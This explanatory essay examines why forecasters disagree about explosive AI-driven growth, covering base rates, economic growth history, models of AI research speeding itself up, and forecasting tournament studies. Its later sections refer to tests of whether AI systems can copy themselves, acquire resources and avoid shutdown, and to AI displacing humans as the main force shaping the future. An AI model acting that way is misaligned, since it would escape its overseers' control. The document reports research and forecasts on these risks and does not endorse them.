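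World growth has never exceeded 15% in a year. To estimate the chance that it will at least once in the next 25 years, a forecaster might count the 150 or so years since modern growth became established in the leading economies, which gives 25/176, or about 14%. A forecaster who counts 10,000 years, back to the beginnings of farming, gets 25/10,026, or about 0.25%. Both apply the same rule to the same fact, but the first estimate is almost 60 times the second.

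The 2022 tournament asked about the 78 years up to 2100. Working backwards from its results shows how far into the past each group would have had to look to reach its forecast using this rule alone.

| Years without the event | Counting from about | Chance in the next 25 years | Chance in the next 78 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1870 | 14% | 34% |
| 330 | 1690 | 7% | 19%, the experts' median |
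| 2,750 | 730 BC | 0.9% | 2.75%, the superforecasters' median |
| 10,000 | 8000 BC | 0.25% | 0.8% |

The experts' forecast matches a count that begins shortly before the Industrial Revolution, and the superforecasters' forecast matches one that begins around the time of Homer. Probably nobody in the tournament reasoned this way, but the table shows that both forecasts fall within the range the outside view gives.

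Both ends of that range are hard to defend. In 5000 BC almost everyone lived by hunting, gathering or simple farming, so the world economy could not have grown by 15% in a year, and thousands of such years are weak evidence about 2050. Starting the count in 1870 avoids this problem but leaves much less evidence, so the rule's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. That assumption puts the chance of 15% growth in the first year at 50%, which nobody in 1870 would have believed.

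Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, dealt with this weakness in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report that estimates when human-level AI will arrive. He replaced the 50% starting chance with a much lower one, using 1 in 300 as a central value. If the starting chance is 1 in k, the formula becomes m/(n + m + k − 1). For growth above 15%, counting from 1870, a starting chance of 1 in 300 lowers the probability by 2100 from 34% to about 15%. If the count instead covers 10,000 years without such growth, the starting chance hardly affects the result.

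### Growth has sped up before

The rule also assumes that the chance of the event never changes, and the history of growth gives reason to doubt this. A forecaster in 1750 might have asked whether the world economy would be growing steadily by 2% a year within 150 years. Given 10,000 years without such growth, the rule puts the chance at about 1.5%, yet the economy was growing at that rate by 1900. The example is chosen with hindsight, and a forecaster who bet on no change in each of the hundred centuries before 1750 would have won nearly every time, but the same bet would then have missed the most important change.

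In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for a pattern in how the growth rate had changed. He divided estimates of world output over two million years into periods of hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years in the hunting period, every 900 years in the farming period and every 15 years in the industrial period. In each period, output grew a few hundredfold, or about eight doublings, before a much faster period began.

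Hanson counts doublings of the economy instead of the years used in Laplace's rule. Changes like the Industrial Revolution are extremely rare when measured in years, but they have come fairly regularly when measured in doublings, and the industrial economy has already doubled almost as many times as the farming economy did. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within the next century, in which the economy would double in days. The evidence is weak because the pattern contains only two changes, one of which happened about 10,000 years ago.

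In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The curve is hyperbolic, meaning growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger, until output becomes infinite at a definite date. His central estimate for that date was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but took the result as a sign that the long-run trend is unstable and that steady growth may not be the economy's natural state.

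In the simplest version of such a curve, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, and it equals 1 divided by the number of years left until the end date. If that date is 2047, growth would have been 2% in 1997 and 4% in 2022, and it would reach 10% in 2037. Roodman's curve has a somewhat different shape, but on any curve that reaches infinity in 2047, growth would be rising steeply by now. Instead, world growth peaked at about 5% a year around the 1960s and has since been closer to 3%.

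The main reply to the idea of ever-faster growth is that growth did accelerate, but the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, and even earlier in the leading economy. The usual explanation is population. For most of history, when people produced more food, more children survived, and the larger population had more ideas, which raised output again. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, families in richer countries began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked in the late 1960s, and higher output no longer led to faster population growth.

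Researchers also dispute how smooth the earlier acceleration was. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the economic figures for ancient times are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. Economists mostly produce these figures by estimating population and assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The figures might fit equally well with long periods of slow growth followed by a single large change, the Industrial Revolution.

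Grace's data include a hyperbolic trend that did not last. British warships grew at an accelerating rate until the 1860s, along a curve that would have reached infinite size by the end of that decade. In the 1850s the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its size was roughly 400 years ahead of the older trend if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic. The ship ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Grace asks whether shipbuilders had hit a constraint they had not met before.

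In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson accepted that the population loop had broken and that, without some new source of ideas, growth will probably slow as populations stop growing. But if AI systems can do research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and restart the loop. He concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth this century. We can't tell from history whether AI will make up for the lack of population growth, because until recently machines could do little of a researcher's job.

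### Whether history alone produces the forecasts

Some teams in the 2022 tournament reasoned from the past. Hadshar quotes one team whose members disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, mainly because some looked at recent trends and others took "the long view". Those taking the long view pointed out that "the concept of AI has been around for ~75 years with many optimistic predictions". Another team wrote that "more often than not predictions of the future tend to be wildly optimistic". A third warned that progress can look exponential in the early part of an S-shaped curve and that "it's impossible to determine where the inflection point will be". It also cited driverless cars as a precedent, where the first 90% of the problem took only about 10% of the work.

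These quotations are only a rough guide to what superforecasters thought, because the teams wrote their reasons jointly and Hadshar does not separate the superforecasters' arguments from the experts'. The passages are also about AI itself, not the growth question.

Some of the same teams also drew the opposite lesson from past predictions, noting that machine-learning researchers had often reached milestones sooner than experts expected. Both lessons have some truth because they draw on different kinds of prediction. Long-range promises of human-level AI had repeatedly failed, while short-range forecasts of what AI systems would do next had often been too cautious. A forecaster asked about 2050 has to decide which record is the better guide.

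Base rates alone would have given a later date for advanced AI than the superforecasters' median of 2060. Researchers began trying to build thinking machines in about 1956 and had not succeeded by 2022, 66 years later. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success within the next 67 years, or by 2089. Davidson's lower starting chance would make the date later still. One tournament team cited the estimates in his report, which were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, and Hadshar lists them among the arguments for AI arriving sooner.

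On a different question, superforecasters were much closer to Davidson's figures. The follow-up survey asked for the chance that, by 2070, cheap AI systems would be able to fully replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. The median superforecaster gave 13% and the median expert 25%. That could reflect base-rate reasoning, but the question's wording clearly affected the answers a great deal, since during the tournament superforecasters had given about a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100.

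The steadiness of economic growth seems to have mattered more for what superforecasters expected after such AI arrives. In the same survey they gave a 3.8% chance of world growth above 15% by 2070, a little under a third of their figure for AI that can replace human labour. The experts gave 16%, about two-thirds of their own figure for such AI. These ratios of medians are crude, but they suggest that many superforecasters doubted that even a complete substitute for human workers would make the economy grow that fast.

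Other people with the same history to draw on have thought explosive growth much more likely. On Metaculus (2020), a website where anyone can enter forecasts, a group of 174 people gave a 58% chance that the world economy will grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. People choose which questions to answer, so the group probably includes many who already take the idea seriously. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues review, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also list regulatory and physical obstacles that could prevent it.

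The change in superforecasters' forecasts is the clearest sign that they use more than base rates. Under Laplace's rule, every year without success moves the expected date further away. Between 2022 and 2026, a forecaster who followed the rule would have moved the date for advanced AI from 2089 to 2097. Over the same period, the median superforecaster's date moved from 2060 to 2047, even though the 2047 forecast was for a harder target.

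## The case that AI research can speed itself up

Many AI specialists give the history of earlier technologies little weight because people did the research that improved them. Electric motors, for example, changed factories but did not design better motors. AI systems already write code and run experiments for their own developers. If they come to do most of this work, each improvement in AI will add to the research effort that produces the next one.

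In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Good's term for a period in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

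Their argument rests partly on the supply of researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems, according to the paper's summary by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Training another person takes years, but a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. The paper focuses on software because developers can change it faster than they can build chip factories and data centres, as Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* explains.

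### When the loop accelerates

Good was too confident that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI could take over all AI research without causing one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise faster than AI adds research effort.

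Their starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. When A doubles, the same result takes half the computing. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. It is high if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and low or negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort adds. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work.

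Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = A^(φ − 1) × R^λ

If φ is below 1 and research effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others, who found φ well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Companies in those industries kept up steady progress only by continually increasing their research effort.

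Now suppose that AI does the research, and that each doubling of A lets a company do twice as much research on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, so A can replace R in the equation:

growth rate = A^(φ + λ − 1)

Growth accelerates only if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the sum is 1, A grows at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the work. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(φ + λ − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before.

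The outcome can depend on small differences. The table compares two values of λ. In both columns, φ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| φ + λ | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.07 times |
| Time for the first three doublings | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |
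| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

With λ at 0.6, the doublings shorten so that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. As with Roodman's curve, some limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop the process. With λ at 0.4, A keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first few years, though, because a researcher with imperfect measurements of A could easily mistake three doublings in 2.8 years for three in 3.2.

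Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that runaway growth of this kind is harder to reach than economists' models suggest. In the equation above, every small improvement immediately makes research faster. In practice, a developer has to train, test and install each new system before it can help build the next. If each round takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year, and AI cannot improve infinitely by a fixed date. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each round could bring a larger improvement than the last.

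### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, the return to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

As long as φ is below 1, φ + λ is greater than 1 exactly when r is greater than 1. In the table above, r is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and 0.8 when λ is 0.4. Researchers can estimate r from past data without knowing φ or λ, because when software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

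Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that A triples each year in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Research staff and computing power for experiments at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year. That makes r about 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

Other estimates of how fast A improves would give much higher or lower values of r. The table shows r calculated the same way from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

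| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in A | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small training runs | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest training runs | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The highest figure for r is probably too high. The table assumes that research effort grew threefold, but effort has lately grown faster, which lowers r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

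Chan and colleagues use historical data from three areas of AI research, where the central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to Dong Jing's article on the paper for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. From these estimates, they calculate that if AI fully automated the research and these returns lasted, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

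Values of r in this range do not produce such a rapid increase by themselves. With λ at 0.6 and r at 1.2, the pace takes about 13 times as long to rise tenfold as A takes to double the first time. For the pace to rise tenfold within a year and a half, that first doubling would have to take about six weeks. At a threefold yearly improvement, A now doubles in about seven and a half months. With r at 1.9 and the same λ, the first doubling could take three and a half months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much faster research becomes as soon as AI takes it over.

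Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less confident result with a more detailed model. He separates gains in capability, which let AI take on more research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let it do more of the tasks it can already perform on the same chips. With a fixed number of chips, a lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and faster gains in one cannot make up for slow gains in the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is borderline. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the model's runs across a range of plausible inputs. Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, the largest share of any input.

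### How much AI adds to research today

In the equation so far, doubling A doubles research effort. That would be true at a company where AI did all the research, but people still do much of it, so the loop is weaker.

To estimate how much weaker, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI into one score. In past data, a doubling of A corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, or about 15% more effort for each point.

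They then compare this threshold with what AI companies report. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Between February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and mid-2026, the score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling A raises research effort by a little less than half.

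Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the same calculation gives only 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about technology, puts the shortfall at five to ten times. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but without a sudden explosion.

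An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase, since AI adds more to research as it learns to do more of the job. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They expect the return per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much of their research budgets companies may have to spend on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. If companies spend these budgets efficiently, the effort gained per point depends on that share and on how much a better AI system is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. They derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for the second quantity from a 2023 study. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers. At 0.15,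 even the whole budget would barely be enough. The companies have published almost nothing about the share they spend now.

### The laboratories' own measurements

The clearest sign that AI is taking over more of the research comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that its AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is not an independent measurement. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

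Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code to the company's products per day as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a model can easily write more code than a problem needs.

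Anthropic's comparison of research decisions bears more directly on whether AI research can speed itself up. In April 2026, an early version of its Mythos model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from about half for the Claude models of 2025. The company also says it has not built a system that could design and develop its successor without people, and that running an experiment is different from deciding which questions are worth studying.

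In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. That fits the 26% figure. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long and go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Progress could still have sped up by 50%, since Anthropic was testing for a doubling.

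More recent evidence points to a larger effect. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that, if the assessment is right, AI already speeds up AI research much more than he had expected. Tom Davidson, whose work on the history of growth came up earlier and who co-wrote the September paper with Hinton, now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before. He changed his mind less about whether an explosion would follow, because the speed-up so far does not show whether the loop would keep getting stronger with a fixed supply of chips.

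### Computing power

An AI researcher needs chips to run on and to test its ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other development work, and 10% for the final training of released models. If a company added a million AI researchers but no chips, many of them would have to wait to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a large test, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go. If better researchers can choose fewer and smaller tests, they can get more out of the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tested this in 2025 by studying how companies reacted to changing prices, but their results were inconclusive. Staff and computing power have also grown at similar rates, which makes it hard to tell which produced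 the progress.

Computing power may also limit new ideas because some algorithms work best at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent algorithms bring larger gains in big training runs than in small ones (shown in the first two rows of the table of estimates). A company that stopped adding chips might therefore soon run out of useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became scarce, developers would have reason to look for algorithms that do well with fewer, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

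In a 2026 research note for METR, where they both work, Whitfill and Cunningham summed up their view of these and other limits. They do not find the evidence for any of the limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their own estimate of the loop's strength "very loose".

### Weak links

Some steps of AI research may be hard to automate even if chips are plentiful. Jones calls such steps "weak links", because the slowest one limits the whole process. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast.

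Something similar can happen within AI software. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot. Even if AI reduced the first cost to nothing, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows, are quite likely.

An experiment by Cunningham and others at METR, published in July 2026, suggests how a spurt might end. They asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task many people had already competed on. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The result comes from a single agent run on a single task, so another model or problem could give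 a different result.

The reply to the weak-link argument is that the limit on acceleration may keep rising as AI takes over more tasks. In the example above, it rises from tenfold to a hundredfold when the human share falls from 10% to 1%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews the debate among economists and contrasts Jones's view with the finding by Davidson and three co-authors that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. But the last tasks could be the hardest to automate, and choosing which problems to study may be one of them.

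Even if AI research keeps speeding itself up, the rest of the economy might not follow. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and making algorithms faster. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these "narrow" abilities than in the ones most jobs require. A forecaster could therefore accept the whole argument about AI research and still expect fairly ordinary economic growth.

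### From the mechanism to a forecast

If the mechanism is right, a long period of steady growth does not rule out acceleration, because the same φ and λ can produce both. With φ at 0.5, λ at 0.6 and a research workforce that grows by 2% a year, A settles into growth of 2.4% a year for as long as the workforce keeps growing at that rate. If AI does the research instead, the same values make growth accelerate. A base rate from the period when people did the research is therefore weak evidence about growth once AI does it.

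Progress could also become much faster than today's for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose that automation increased research effort a thousandfold, from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions. With λ at 0.4, progress would at first become about 16 times as fast. Each doubling of A would take 7% longer than the last, but A would have to double about 40 times before the pace fell back to where it started. The initial jump would be much smaller if experiments needed far more chips than companies have, so the supply of chips could matter more over the first few years than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

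The mechanism does not imply a date for full automation, and specialists disagree widely about it. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its successor on its own by the end of 2028.

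A forecaster who agrees with Clark about the chance of full automation by 2028, and treats Tadepalli's 49% as the chance that an explosion follows, would put the chance of both at about 29%. One who uses the same 49% but gives full automation by 2028 only a 16% chance would put it at 8%. In the acceleration pilot, the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, though the question was about a threefold speed-up by 2029, not an explosion. People who agree about how the loop works could be that far apart only because they expect automation at different times.

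## Whether generalists lack technical knowledge

A forecaster might expect automation to come late simply because they don't know how far AI has advanced. Superforecasters divide their attention among elections, wars, epidemics and interest rates, most of which a careful newspaper reader can follow well enough. AI is harder to follow that way because companies release new systems every few months and much of the evidence about them appears only in technical papers. Someone who last tried a chatbot a year ago may still judge AI by the mistakes it made then.

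Out-of-date knowledge can't explain the whole gap by itself, though. Suppose AI doubles on some measure every six months. A forecaster whose knowledge is a year old starts four times too low, but if they get the rate of progress right, they will date any later milestone only a year late. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart. To produce a gap that large, missing knowledge would also have to make superforecasters expect slower progress, for example by leading them to mistake real advances for hype.

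### What participants reported

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament and was more worried about AI than most, thought something like this had happened. In a review on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, he wrote that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes his admission that he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped", because he had spent so much time on the forum that he had mostly forgotten intelligent people could think otherwise.

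McCluskey did change one participant's mind on a technical point. The participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI system could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and he began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had similar doubts that never came up.

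Some superforecasters were open about what they didn't know. In a later study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to forecast the price of computing power. One sceptic without AI expertise wrote that he was "operating completely outside of my area of expertise", and another relied mostly on crude estimates of current trends. The 2022 tournament team that thought training costs were flat was wrong, because those costs were rising quickly.

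The tournament's experts may not have known much more about AI than the superforecasters. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only some of the participants because the organisers had divided them up, but his impression fits the small number of AI specialists who gave dates for advanced AI. If most of the experts were not AI specialists either, a lack of technical knowledge among superforecasters is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two groups.

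### Four months of discussion in 2022

If missing knowledge caused the gap between superforecasters and experts, sharing that knowledge should have closed it. The tournament gave participants plenty of opportunity to share it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

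The two groups' forecasts did not converge after they worked in mixed teams. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

The lack of agreement counts against the knowledge explanation only if participants shared what they knew, and their accounts suggest that many did not. The tournament had 59 questions. McCluskey recalls that the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought discussion had stopped being very useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Damien Laird, another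 participant, noticed that his team posted less as the tournament went on. Alexander suggested that even a clever person may not absorb an unfamiliar argument in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions.

Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for threats other than AI, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, although the difference was largest for AI. Knowing little about machine learning can't explain superforecasters' lower estimates for nuclear war. Alexander points out that the two groups made similar forecasts wherever clear past data existed, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. This weakens the broader explanation that superforecasters gave lower estimates because generalists know less than specialists about every subject. Superforecasters seem to have been able to find and use technical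 information when it settled the matter.

### Eight weeks with more time and fewer questions

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next study, which ran in April and May 2023, partly to answer the complaint that participants had not engaged properly. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were skeptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

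The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The study is only indirect evidence about acceleration because this question concerns danger rather than speed. But many of the arguments were about how fast AI would advance, and the researchers also asked about economic growth and self-improving AI.

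The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's positions and look for questions that might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

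Afterwards, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection and four lowered them, and the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six of the eleven lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

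Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the participants understood one another. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and its list for the opposing position mostly matched the one its opponents had written. The researchers call this moderate evidence that poor understanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, but add that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to acquire.

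The sceptics spent their 80 hours mainly on reading, writing forecasts and debating. A person can learn the arguments for rapid progress that way without getting the sense of what AI can do that comes from working with it every day. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that the sceptics had not simply missed the arguments, but weaker evidence that more familiarity with the systems would have made no difference.

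### Which events would have narrowed the gap

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change people's minds. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They asked each participant how likely each event was and what probability of catastrophe the participant would give if it happened.

The most useful question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, no other question was expected to reduce their disagreement more.

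Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The researchers combined the pair's own estimates into a 22% chance that METR would find them. Weighted by that chance, the expected gap is between 21 and 22 points, about 5% smaller than at the start. Most of the narrowing would come from Yael worrying less after some years without bad news.

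The effect is so small partly because people who think something very unlikely must also think it unlikely that they will soon change their minds. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also believe there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the figure above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1% if the METR finding occurred, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

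The groups' forecasts of the events themselves are better evidence about technical knowledge. The table gives their median probabilities for questions about AI's abilities and its economic effects.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI programming | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% | 10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% |
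| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 10% |
| Computing needed for the best result in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| World growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

The sceptics expected slightly more from AI in programming and mathematics than the concerned group did, which is evidence that their idea of what AI could do was not out of date. The large differences are on the questions about AI improving itself and the economy speeding up. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions, and each median comes from at most eleven people, so small differences mean little. But the difference on economic growth is large, with the sceptics' answers ranging from 0.1% to 11.2% and the concerned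 group's from 15% to 75%.

### Later or never

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. McCluskey had guessed that about half of the 2022 disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. That source of disagreement had nearly disappeared among participants in the 2023 study.

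The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

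The sceptics mostly expected the same bad outcomes, but later. The researchers asked about a group of AI-caused outcomes that included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the rows do not add up exactly. The two groups' forecasts are fairly close over a thousand years, although few people would claim they can forecast that far ahead. The question about economic growth above 15% stopped at 2070, so its answers can't be used to tell "later" from "never".

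The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that AI could not do, as had happened with driverless cars. They also thought that physical skills would lag behind mental ones and that companies might run short of useful training data. Two said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do. A specialist might correct a belief about training data or robots. But the sceptics also thought that powerful AI might cost too much to use or that governments might restrict it, and knowing more about machine learning would not help much in judging either possibility.

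### The same facts, weighed differently

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually turn out wrong. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps and thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide.

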